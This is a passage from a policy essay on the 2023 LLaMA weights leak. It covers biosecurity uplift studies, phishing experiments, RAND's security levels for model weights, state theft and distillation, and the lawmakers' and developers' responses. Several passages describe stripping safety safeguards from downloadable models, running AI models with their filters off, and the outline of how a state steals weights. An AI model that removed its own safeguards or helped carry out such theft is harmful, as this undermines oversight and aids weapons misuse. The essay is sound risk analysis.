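Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of more capable models would help people acquire biological weapons, however good the models' safeguards were. In the blog post *Public Weights?* (2023), Jeff Kaufman, who worked with some of them at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, said he thought they had mixed up two claims. He agreed that they had shown how easily people can remove safeguards once they have the weights. But he thought they also seemed to suggest that current models already helped people to cause a pandemic, which the hackathon could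 not test because it had no group working without a model.

Kaufman wanted a follow-up with a group that had no language model. He guessed that this group would probably do "quite a bit worse", although a prediction market put the chance of this at 17%. Even that experiment would be imperfect, because someone with more than a few hours could take a biology class or pay an expert.

Gopal and colleagues anticipated the objection that the information was already on the internet. They replied that models make information easier to find and understand, and that people are more likely to attempt something that looks feasible. This argument is reasonable, but testing whether the model saved time or made the plan look easier would require a comparison group with only internet access. The researchers also reported that they could get the missing information out of the altered model themselves. That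 is weak evidence about beginners, since the researchers already knew what to ask and could recognise a wrong answer.

The hackathon's best-supported result, that removing safeguards changes what a model will say, has held up. Later studies repeatedly found that people could remove the safeguards in downloadable models at low cost, though the original LLaMA had none.

### Experiments with an internet-only group

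Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from January 2024, one by RAND and one by OpenAI, that included the comparison missing from earlier work. Both found that language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone.

Newer models produced a very different result on written and computer-based tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave difficult biology problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. People with access to leading models from mid-2025 were 4.16 times more accurate than people with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets of problems that experts had also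 tried.

The sample was small, ten of the participants switched between the two conditions, and a few found some of the questions online. Still, the difference is large and suggests that Kaufman's guess was right, at least for these stronger models. The models often scored higher on their own than novices did with the models' help, so people were sometimes making the answers worse.

Answering questions is only part of making a weapon. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested people in a real laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates, to spend eight weeks trying a series of tasks modelled on producing a virus, with or without language models. The participants received safety training but no scientific instruction, and the models had their safety filters turned off.

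Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%, respectively. The work was much harder than they expected, which left too few successes to reveal a moderate effect. If the models had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time.

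The trial showed signs of a smaller benefit. About 69% of the people with models grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of those without, and the group with models got further at nearly every intermediate step. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial, they estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so models might have slightly reduced people's chances or more than doubled them. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

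The two studies suggest that mid-2025 models gave novices far more help with knowledge than with practical work. But neither tested how much downloadable weights add to that help. Testing that would require a third group using a hosted model with its normal safeguards. About 90% of Zhang and colleagues' participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite safeguards, so having the weights might have added little for them.

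The gap between hosted and downloadable models may have grown since then. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind strengthened the protections on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. If hosted models become harder to misuse, a downloadable model of the same ability adds more risk by comparison.

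### Ladish's objection

Ladish told Filan in 2024 that it makes no real difference whether a harmful answer takes two seconds to get from a Llama model or five seconds to find on Google. For biological weapons, Ladish thought the main obstacle was that few people are both able and willing to make them. A model that gave ten times as many people the ability could matter a great deal, so the right kind of test was to compare results with and without the model.

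Ladish objected that this approach left out "the most important part", the dangers from much more capable future systems. If developers keep publishing the weights of ever stronger models, someone might eventually use them, or insights from studying them, to build systems that act on their own and improve themselves. An assessment of how much today's models help fraudsters or terrorists would miss this risk.

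Ladish said the Stanford position paper he was discussing, almost certainly Kapoor and colleagues', did not mention the issue, but a footnote in it sets such takeover scenarios aside as speculative. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledged that their method could not cover unforeseen dangers. In 2026 Tse and colleagues also left loss of control out of their framework, because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse than offering a hosted model does.

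That lack of evidence is not very reassuring, since nobody can run a comparison on systems that don't exist yet. But Ladish's argument doesn't show that releasing a model like LLaMA brings such systems closer. It is a good reason to repeat the assessment as models improve, and to consider what people could build from a model as well as what they could do with it directly, but not to stop comparing models with the alternatives.

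### Why LLaMA is a poor guide to stronger models

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes marginal risk as one way to assess open-weight models, but warns that it is hard to estimate and that small increases can add up. If ten releases in a row each raise the risk of some harm by 5% over the previous level, together they raise it by 63%. Developers can miss this if they compare each model only with the last one. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend regular reviews of the cumulative trend.

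They also report that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools, nearly three years after Kapoor and colleagues called for such comparisons. Under their framework, open-weight models that would surpass the best closed ones get the most testing, and those well behind get lighter checks. Developers should test what a skilled attacker could get out of the weights after altering them, not just how the model behaves as released. OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models this way in 2025 and reported that the altered versions stayed below its threshold for high-risk abilities, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

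That result may not hold for the next generation of models. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note that developers of closed models have reported approaching critical risk thresholds. The best open-weight models are about six to twelve months behind, so they could soon cross those thresholds.

Results from phishing experiments can quickly go out of date. In Heiding and Park's test, GPT-4's emails did much worse than those designed by people. In a similar experiment about a year later, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues found that 54% of recipients clicked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's emails, the same as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% for generic emails. Each group had only about 25 people, so the match with the experts may be partly luck, but the lead over generic emails is too large to attribute to chance. In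 a later test of 7,700 people, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues found that personalised AI emails had almost three times the click rate of generic ones (*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, presented in August 2026).

A modest improvement in a model can also make a big difference to a long task. Suppose a project has ten steps, each with the same chance of success, and one mistake ruins it. If each step has a 70% chance of success, the project succeeds about 3% of the time. At 90% it succeeds about 35% of the time, and at 97% about 74%. Real projects allow second attempts, but the same pattern could explain why Hong and colleagues' participants got further with models but didn't finish more often. A test on a weak model could find almost no effect shortly before a better model produced a large one.

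## Whether the leak says anything about theft by states

Nevo thought the LLaMA leak provided almost no evidence about whether a state could steal a model that its developer was trying to protect. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris in 2024 that Meta had been giving the weights to "pretty much anyone who asked nicely" and clearly did not consider it critical to secure them, so "from a security standpoint, this was not a major event". Nevo said much the same about Miqu, the Mistral model that a customer's employee leaked.

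Nevo overstated two details. Meta turned some applicants away, and people complained about it at the time. Nevo also said that Meta had planned to open-source LLaMA anyway, but in February 2023 the company promised the weights only to researchers. Nevo may have been thinking of Llama 2. Neither correction weakens the argument much, since Meta still let strangers download the model based on a web form.

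### RAND's five classes of attacker

Nevo led the work on *Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND (2024) published after interviews with 32 experts from governments, AI companies and the security industry. It lists 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins. Because amateurs are easier to stop than foreign intelligence services, Nevo and colleagues divided attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. For each class they described a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, at which a system can probably stop such attacks. The staff and budgets below are rough figures Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris.

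| Class | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget | Level needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | An amateur, or a hacker trying the same trick on many targets | One person for several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | A professional hacker looking for easy opportunities | One person for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | A large criminal group, or an insider | Dozens of people, for a criminal group | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
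| OC4 | A state agency on a routine operation | Hundreds of people | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | One of the most capable states on a top-priority operation | Thousands of people | Perhaps $1 billion | SL5 |

Most countries can't run operations above OC4. The most capable countries can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year and save OC5 operations for the few targets that matter most to them.

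Each security level adds measures to the one below:

- At SL1, a company keeps sensitive data inside the organisation and uses ordinary protections such as multifactor authentication.
- At SL2, it keeps the weights on servers rather than on people's own devices, and pays outsiders to test its defences.
- At SL3, it cuts the number of people with access and makes the rest work through software that hinders copying.
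- At SL4, it isolates the machines that store the weights and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave them.

SL5 has to withstand OC5 operations, and some of the necessary technology does not exist yet. Jeffrey Ladish, the former Anthropic security worker who called the LLaMA leak predictable, discussed this in a February 2024 talk, published as *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish, 2024). He said RAND thought the research might take as long as five years, and he guessed that reaching SL5 would cost about a third of an AI company's budget.

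### Where the leaker fits

The person who leaked LLaMA belongs in OC1 if judged by effort, because as far as anyone knows they worked alone, spent nothing and did not break into anything. But they also misused authorised access, which makes them an insider, and RAND puts insiders in OC3 alongside criminal syndicates.

RAND grouped the two because the defences against them overlap and cost about the same. The grouping is sensible for a company planning its defences but unhelpful for describing one person. By RAND's definition, each class has all the abilities of the classes below it, and there is no sign that the leaker had the skills of even an OC2 hacker.

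The security levels do not fit the leak any better, because they describe how well an organisation guards weights it holds itself. Meta had sent LLaMA to machines it did not control, under a licence with no security rules, which goes against the SL1 measure of keeping sensitive data internal. The leak was therefore not a test of even the lowest level, and it is little evidence of how Meta guarded its own servers, except that Meta was slow to shut off the leaker's download link.

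A state that wanted LLaMA in February 2023 would not have needed any kind of attack. Meta invited applications from academics and laboratories worldwide, so one of the state's agencies could have asked a friendly university researcher to apply.

RAND refers to the leak only in passing. The opening chapter mentions "at least one known case (and arguably two)" in which someone irreversibly leaked one of the most capable models of its time. It does not name LLaMA there, but a footnote cites The Verge's article about it, along with one about Miqu. Nevo and colleagues used the leaks to introduce the subject, but relied on the experts' opinions and on documented attacks against other computer systems to judge which attacks were feasible.

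### Five differences

| | The LLaMA leak | State theft of a guarded model |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised holders | Unknown, perhaps hundreds or thousands | Hundreds of employees, even at careful companies in 2024 |
| Developer's intent to protect | Weak: a web form and a licence | Much stronger |
| Taker's resources | One approved download link | Up to $10 million for a routine operation, perhaps $1 billion for a top priority |
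| Does the result become public? | At once | Perhaps years later, perhaps never |
| Who gains | Anyone with a torrent program | Mainly one state |

Meta's release and a company that keeps its weights private are most alike in the number of people who have access. If hundreds of employees can read the weights, the company shares some of Meta's problem, which is that many people could leak them. But the company knows these people, pays them and can watch what they do on its computers.

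Developers now try much harder to protect their models than Meta did with LLaMA. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarised a Financial Times investigation that found OpenAI hiring from the CIA and walling off parts of its offices. Meta's Superintelligence Lab now occupies a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

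A state also has to do far more than LLaMA's leaker did. In the typical theft Nevo described to Rodriguez and Harris, the attacker gets an employee to open a message or web page that secretly runs code on the employee's computer, moves from there to the company's servers, finds the weights, and copies them out without setting off an alarm. Each step may require a zero-day, a flaw the software's developer does not yet know about.

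States have unusual ways of collecting zero-days. China requires any researcher or organisation with a presence in the country to report newly found flaws to the government, and Nevo said the government passes them to its hacking agencies. A state may also know of methods of attack before other people do. Academics discovered a powerful code-breaking technique called differential cryptanalysis in the late 1980s. IBM later disclosed that it had known about the technique since the mid-1970s and had discussed it with America's National Security Agency (NSA).

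A stockpile of software flaws matters because companies rely on several layers of defence. Suppose an attacker has to get through three independent layers. Someone with a 10% chance at each will succeed about once in 1,000 attempts. A state that knows of flaws in most of the company's software, and so has an 80% chance at each layer, will succeed about half the time. A company could therefore stop ordinary criminals for years and still be an easy target for a state. LLaMA's leaker didn't have to get through any layers, so the leak cannot help estimate either attacker's chance of success.

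The torrent gave LLaMA to everyone at once, so nobody got much of an advantage over anyone else. A state that steals a model secretly may gain years on its rivals, and the developer won't know to respond. Ladish also worried that such a state might strip out any precautions that slow the model down. He told Filan that a state that has to steal a model is behind in the race, so it has a strong incentive to do this.

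### Insiders

The leak might still be informative about theft by states, because states use insiders too. RAND's list of attack methods includes bribing employees, extorting them and getting a spy hired. The experts Nevo and colleagues interviewed disagreed about many methods, but they generally agreed that insiders were a serious risk.

According to Constantin, Anthropic said in a filing before its stock market listing that it had been targeted by "individuals seeking employment under false identities", and warned that states or competitors could pressure staff after they joined. The company has recruited people from American intelligence agencies to watch for threats among its employees.

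The LLaMA leak illustrates that anyone who has a full copy of a company's weights can pass it on, whatever they have signed. This was hardly in doubt before 2023, and it no longer applies to most employees once a company reaches SL3, because they can use the weights without being able to copy them.

The leak does not help estimate how likely an employee is to cooperate with a state, because LLaMA's leaker came forward unprompted and a state can look for the employee who is easiest to recruit. Ladish described how Chinese hackers stole 22 million personnel records from the American government, including forms on which applicants for security clearances had listed their debts, past relationships and foreign contacts. An agency with such records can use them to decide whom to approach instead of waiting for a volunteer.

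### Thefts that nobody hears about

Leaks like those of LLaMA and Miqu are visible because the leaker's aim is to publish the files, while a state that steals a model has every reason to hide the theft. The two cases therefore don't show that only careless companies lose their weights.

The hack of SolarWinds, an American company that makes software for managing computer networks, shows how long a state can stay hidden. Hackers whom experts link to Russia's foreign intelligence service put a secret entrance into the company's software updates, which about 18,000 organisations installed. The hackers then chose more than 200 of these organisations to spy on, including Microsoft and the Pentagon, and controlled every intrusion by hand. According to Nevo, they went undetected for about 14 months before a security firm noticed odd activity on some clients' networks. The public still does not know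 everything they took.

People discovered that case, but Ladish said that most attacks by states are never detected. He pointed to leaked NSA records, where most of the listed targets have never appeared in any public report of a hack. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed likewise said that the great majority of major state operations they knew of had never become public.

If each theft of weights had a 10% chance of becoming public, and states had already carried out five, there would be a 59% chance that none had become public. With ten thefts, the chance would still be 35%. The lack of public cases is therefore compatible with several thefts, but it is just as compatible with none and is not evidence that any have happened.

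Thefts by states from other industries are a better guide to this risk than the LLaMA leak. Ladish's main example was the F-35 fighter. The United States had spent more than $50 billion on its intellectual property alone and badly wanted to protect it. Chinese hackers got many of the plans by breaking into less secure companies involved in the project and using them to reach others. AI developers also share systems with suppliers, and the people who got into Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 apparently came through one of Anthropic's vendors.

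The comparison with aircraft plans is imperfect because weights are much larger files, and RAND assumed that the size of leading models would make unauthorised copying easier to notice. But a thief can use stolen weights as soon as they have enough computing power, whereas a plane's plans are useless without factories and years of engineering.

### The Chinese military's chatbot

A leak can also help states directly by giving them a model they would otherwise have to steal. The most cited case comes from a Reuters story of 1 November 2024, reprinted in Daily Maverick as *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024). In a paper that June, six Chinese researchers from three institutions described ChatBIT, a chatbot they had built with one of Meta's models to gather and process intelligence and help with operational decisions. Two of the institutions were under the Academy of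 Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body.

The important question for the leak is which Llama they used, and copies of the Reuters story disagree:

| Outlet | Model named |
|---|---|
| The Japan Times (2024) | Llama 2 13B |
| OODA Loop's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* | Llama 13B |
| The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* | Llama-13B |

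"Llama 13B" could mean Llama 2 or the leaked original LLaMA, since both came in a 13-billion-parameter size. The Japan Times copy of the Reuters report names Llama 2, and every copy that describes the model's status calls it publicly available or open-source, which suits Llama 2 better. But the sentence in The Japan Times is missing some words, as if an editor had been partway through changing it, so the "2" may have been a mistake that Reuters later removed. Meta's ban on military use doesn't show which model was meant, because the original LLaMA licence had one too.

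The evidence suggests that ChatBIT was built on Llama 2 but does not prove it. If so, the leak contributed nothing to ChatBIT. Even if the researchers started with the original LLaMA, a better model of the same size had been free to download for 11 months when their paper appeared, so the leak gave them little they could not have had anyway.

ChatBIT shows that military researchers will use an American model when they can download it, and that a licence does not stop them. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, likewise noted that Meta's rules against military use of its later models were hard to enforce. William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Reuters he doubted that anyone could keep China out, because Chinese and American scientists collaborate too closely, according to Profit's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*.

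Chinese agencies may also have downloaded the leaked weights in March 2023 and said nothing. But the original LLaMA was weaker than models that OpenAI was already selling access to, so it probably would not have given them a great advantage.

### Zuckerberg's argument from theft

In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg used the ease of theft as an argument for publishing weights. He wrote, in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Open Source AI Better for US as China Will Steal Tech Anyway*, that America's adversaries are great at espionage and that "stealing models that fit on a thumb drive is relatively easy". He added that most technology companies were far from making it harder. He argued that closing models to keep them from China would therefore fail, and would mostly hurt the United States and its allies, along with smaller companies that depend on open models.

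Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for tighter control in an essay the same month. Pablo Chavez, a former head of public policy at Google Cloud, compared the two essays for the newsletter ChinaTalk. The newsletter introduced his comparison by asking whether AI espionage is preventable.

Zuckerberg was right about the state of security. In February 2024 Ladish guessed that most leading developers were between SL2 and SL3, which would leave them exposed to even moderately funded state operations. Size is also little obstacle to carrying a model away, since the weights of GPT-4 probably take up terabytes and a drive that holds that much fits in a pocket.

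However, the size of the drive matters only once a thief has reached the weights. A company can make the weights much harder to reach and slower to copy. Sending two terabytes takes about 44 hours at 100 megabits per second. If hardware limits the connection to one megabit per second, it takes about six months, which gives the company far more time to notice.

Experts disagree about how well such measures work against the best attackers. Some of those whom Nevo's team consulted thought that standard industry practice would stop any state, and others thought that nothing physically possible would. Nevo rejected both views. Known hacks rule out the first, and states are also known to have failed to get some information they wanted, which counts against the second. If a state has an 80% chance of stealing each model, keeping the weights secret still protects one in five. Zuckerberg's argument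 for publishing weights therefore works only if theft is close to certain, and the poor security he described at companies is as much a reason to improve it as to give up on it.

Zuckerberg also did not address the difference between one thief having a model and everyone having it. Theft by China would not put a model in the hands of fraudsters or terrorist groups, whereas publishing it would. SL3 security is enough to keep out most criminals, so it can be worth having even if China gets through. This argument has little force for LLaMA, which criminals largely ignored, but it would have a great deal for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

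His argument about the harms of secrecy was stronger. Withholding weights hampers universities and small companies whether or not a state steals the model. But the world of only closed models that he warned about has not arrived. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported in October 2026 that China had embraced open-weight models, and that researchers thought this was narrowing its gap with the United States. Companies that cannot get American weights can often use Chinese ones.

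Meta had a commercial interest in the argument and did not apply it to everything. Maginative's *The Illusion of Open Source AI* objected that the company kept its training data secret, which suggested that it saw an advantage in secrecy. A year later Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because of the risks from more advanced AI (Nolan 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*). Meta would have little reason for such care if theft made secrecy pointless.

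The LLaMA leak does not support Zuckerberg's argument or prove that models get out anyway, because no adversary had to steal the weights.

### The public record in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no government or AI developer appears to have publicly confirmed that a state had stolen the weights of a leading model, though there is plenty of evidence that states are trying to spy on AI companies. Constantin's article mentions a bug in an OpenAI meeting room and a Russian charged with stalking employees of the software company Palantir, but neither case is a theft of weights.

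AI companies' security has not caught up with the threat. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to Chinese and other state hackers (also covered in Hindustan Times, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3. Almost three years earlier, Ladish had made an informed guess that most developers were at roughly that level. The Financial Times warned of what could follow from a theft but did not report one.

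Anthropic disputed the reviews, saying that RAND had no access to its internal systems. Yet in its own risk report in August, Anthropic had described sophisticated insiders, and states using new chains of zero-days, as "out of scope" for its safeguards, and had added that no leading developer could stop them. RAND may have got details of the company's defences wrong, but Anthropic agreed with its main point.

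If a leading developer cannot reliably stop a state from stealing its weights, it may not reliably notice the theft either, so the lack of a confirmed theft is only mildly reassuring. It would be more reassuring if developers had reached SL4 and had monitoring good enough to catch most attempts.

### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also copy much of what a model does without obtaining its weights. In distillation, someone sends a hosted model many questions and trains another model on the answers. Stanford's researchers did this on a small scale when they made Alpaca. RAND includes distillation among its 38 methods of attack.

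In September 2026, three American agencies, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA, accused Chinese AI companies of using distillation to extract capabilities from leading American models (Townsend (2026), *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). They named six companies and said the campaigns had targeted Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok (eSecurity Planet (2026), *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*). The agencies also raised the possibility that the Chinese government knew about the campaigns (International Business Times UK (2026), *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms Accused of Stealing Claude, GPT*).

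The accusation is also weak evidence about whether weights have been stolen. The agencies publicly named Chinese companies over distillation, so they might have done the same over stolen weights if they had known of any. But they might also have kept quiet to protect an investigation or a source.

Distillation may be one reason why no theft has come to light, since a company that can buy a model's answers has less need to break in. It may also be getting cheaper. In October 2026, *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) described a flaw at OpenAI that let researchers move records of a model's reasoning from one model to another. But distillation can copy only from the answers the hosted model gives, and the developer can close accounts that send too many queries. A state that wants abilities the developer has blocked still has a reason to steal the weights.

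## How lawmakers and developers responded

Many people made decisions about model weights after the LLaMA leak, but few cited it. Two American senators cited the leak in June 2023, and a group of policy researchers did so later that year. Meta released its next language model openly. By 2026, policymakers in Washington were arguing about Chinese companies that deliberately release their weights.

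### The senators' letter

On 6 June 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the leak. Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, and Hawley was its senior Republican. Their letter is the clearest case of the leak prompting an official response, because they gave the leak as their reason for writing.

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley put the word "leak" in quotation marks in their letter to Meta. They wrote that LLaMA had "regrettably, but predictably" appeared on BitTorrent, and that Meta "should have known" it would spread and must have anticipated abuse. They also noted that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to the company's commercial success.

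The senators' word "predictably" is fair, since Solaiman had called gated downloads unreliable in the month Meta announced LLaMA. But they had no evidence of what anyone at Meta expected. A commercial interest in open models gives Meta a motive for publishing them, but doesn't show that it wanted this one to leak.

The senators also exaggerated how freely Meta had shared the weights, calling the distribution "unrestrained and permissive" although Meta had turned some applicants away. As a warning, they described how people had used Stable Diffusion to make pornographic fakes of real people, and wrote that 96% of such fakes feature women. But in the headline of the article they cited, 96% is the share of deepfake videos that are pornographic.

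Yet they conceded that open research lets outsiders find and help fix a model's flaws, that having the full model allows tests that are harder to run on closed systems such as GPT-4, and that centralising AI could entrench big companies. They preferred central control "at least at this stage" of the technology's development, because a company can update a hosted model when people abuse it, but they did not call for a ban on open release.

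The senators asked nine questions and gave Meta nine days to answer. The most useful ones were about how Meta had shared LLaMA and what it would do next:

- How many researchers had Meta approved, and how had it chosen them?
- What had it done to stop them from publishing the weights?
- Had it considered hosted access, or letting researchers run the model in a restricted environment that Meta provided?
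- When did it think researchers needed full access, despite the risk?
- Had the leak changed its policies, and were there models it would not make public?

Meta had not published how many researchers it had approved. Hosted access was the main alternative to handing out copies of the weights. The last two of the nine questions were about Meta's use of its customers' data and had little to do with the leak.

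Zuckerberg declined VentureBeat's request for comment on the letter. At a company meeting that week he reaffirmed Meta's "commitment to an open science-based approach to AI research", which answered none of the senators' questions.

### The open-source side's objections

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, told VentureBeat that the senators' letter carried an unspoken "or else". He expected lawmakers to start pressing the companies that host open models or do business with their developers, regulating open source without passing a law. Hugging Face and GitHub had already removed LLaMA material at Meta's request, but Meta could invoke copyright law, whereas the letter had no comparable legal force.

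Some critics suspected that Meta's competitors were involved in the senators' letter. William Falcon, chief executive of Lightning AI, said it "almost feels like OpenAI and Congress are working together now". Steven Weber, a professor at Berkeley, thought Microsoft was acting through OpenAI, and compared this to Microsoft's attacks on the free operating system Linux in the late 1990s. Sam Altman had testified before the same subcommittee three weeks earlier and agreed with calls for a new AI regulator. But neither critic offered evidence of coordination, and the senators had also criticised OpenAI, noting that people had used ChatGPT for malware and fraud.

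Christopher Manning, director of the Stanford AI Lab, argued more convincingly that LLaMA's release had made little difference to the spread of language models. He accepted that people could use LLaMA for spam or disinformation. But it was less capable than the largest hosted models, and it was not dramatically bigger than GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model that anyone could already download. An institute backed by the United Arab Emirates had also just published Falcon, a 40-billion-parameter model that Manning considered better than LLaMA. His argument resembles the later idea of marginal risk.

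That was a reasonable view in June, but a model that was new then can't show what the leak added in March. The creator of the chatbot Allie later described the improvement from earlier open models to LLaMA as huge.

Vipul Ved Prakash, whose company Together was building open models from a recreation of LLaMA's training data, dismissed the senators' worry about spam. Prakash, who had helped create a widely used anti-spam system, said spammers had far cheaper ways to write their messages. His argument is convincing for bulk spam but less so for fraud that depends on a long personal conversation. He also compared language models to programming languages, which society doesn't restrict even though some people use them to write malicious programs.

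The senators and their critics mostly argued about whether companies should publish models like LLaMA. Meta had tried to limit who received the model, but apart from the senators' questions, there was little discussion in the exchange of how the company could have done so better.

### The leak in policy papers

Policy researchers made more limited use of the case. Seger and colleagues discussed LLaMA in a footnote to a passage on developers who publish a model's code but withhold its weights. They expected leaks to be frequent, based on this one case and on how easy the files are to share. Small files do make leaks easy, but one case is not enough to estimate how often they happen.

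Seger and colleagues' main argument against publishing the most capable AI models, which does not depend on LLaMA, is that publication would tend to help attackers more than defenders. They drew on earlier work by Shevlane and Dafoe and called this conclusion tentative. Publishing ordinary software often helps defenders, because programmers can usually fix a flaw completely and send the fix to users automatically. Flaws in powerful AI models take longer to study, fixes are seldom complete, and some users have reasons to avoid the fixes.

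Despite the leak, they suggested letting selected auditors and research groups download models, but warned that the developer would have to vet recipients carefully because of the risk of leaks. They also discussed a "research API", a hosted service that gives trusted researchers more freedom to fine-tune a model than ordinary customers have.

They also recommended staged release. A developer first offers a small version of a model on its own servers, watches how people use it, and adds any safeguards it needs before offering a larger one. If it has to add many safeguards, it should expect people to misuse the model once they have the weights and can remove those safeguards. Meta gave researchers the files for all four sizes of LLaMA at once, so it could not hold back the larger models after seeing how people used the smallest.

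RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights also cited the leak in a footnote. In both cases the example helped introduce a risk, but the recommendations did not depend on it.

### Why Bloomberg kept its model

At the end of March 2023, the financial data company Bloomberg described its own language model, BloombergGPT, and explained why it would not release it. One reason was that even limiting access to selected researchers could not guarantee that the model wouldn't leak. Bloomberg's researchers gave no example of a leak, and although they cited LLaMA in the same discussion as a model whose weights people had to apply for, they did not mention that it had leaked.

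The leak had been in the news for three weeks by then, so the researchers probably had it in mind, but they could easily have reached the same conclusion without it.

Bloomberg also had a stronger reason to be careful, because it sells access to financial data collected over decades and had used some of that data to train BloombergGPT. Someone who has a model's weights can sometimes extract long passages of its training text, so sharing the weights might have meant giving away the data. LLaMA posed less of this problem, since Meta said it had trained the model only on publicly available data. BloombergGPT had also learned from many press releases and news articles, and Bloomberg worried that people would use it to imitate them.

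Bloomberg would therefore probably have kept the model private even if LLaMA had never leaked. The leak may have made the company less willing to consider a compromise, such as sharing the weights with a few universities.

### Meta's later models

Meta continued to publish models in 2023 despite the leak and the senators' letter. In June, the month of the letter, it openly released the image model I-JEPA, and in July it published Llama 2. According to Seger and colleagues, Llama 2's licence barred companies with more than 700 million monthly users from using it commercially, and barred everyone from using its output to train other large language models. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, criticised Meta for calling the model open source under these terms.

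Meta had good reasons to publish Llama 2 regardless of the leak. Seger and colleagues noted that publishing models helps a company's reputation and lets it use outsiders' improvements in its own products. Meta had also published the smaller OPT models in 2022, before the leak.

The leak could still have made it easier for Meta to decide to release Llama 2 more widely. By July many hobbyists already had LLaMA and were writing software for it, so Meta could expect them to adopt a successor quickly. Restricting Llama 2 would also have risked another embarrassing leak. Both are plausible reasons for the change, but the timing alone can't show that they influenced Meta.

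Meta launched its first fully closed flagship model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, according to *Large Language Models Proved Smaller Can Win* (Voss, 2026). Voss connected the change with Meta's investment plans, which for 2026 eventually reached $125–145 billion. A company spending that much has an obvious reason not to give its best model to competitors.

Within months Meta was publishing weights again. In August it released Muse Glimmer, an open model with 30 billion parameters, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). Muse Spark Open followed in October. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) called it the strongest American open model "by quite some margin". Lambert wrote that without it and a new model from the American company Reflection, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better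 than the best Western one.

Competition probably explains these changes better than a leak three years earlier. Meta published Llama 2 and kept the original Muse Spark closed, rather than giving the weights to selected researchers as it had with LLaMA. Those choices are consistent with Meta having learned that restricted release is an awkward compromise, but it could have made them for commercial reasons.

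### The 2026 debate on open weights

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. The release prompted American technology companies to campaign in defence of open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

They worried about how Washington might respond. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese AI companies to its Entity List the year before, which would have required American companies to get a licence to use their models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent now raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese developers, and White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling an American model.

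Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported on 22 July 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both been warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Critics, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, said the resulting scrutiny could lead to rules that protect the largest companies from competition. Falcon and Weber had voiced a similar suspicion about the senators' letter in 2023.

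Two days later 25 organisations, including Meta, signed Nvidia's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They admitted that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that closed models can also "be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". By 2 August the letter had 235 signatories, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

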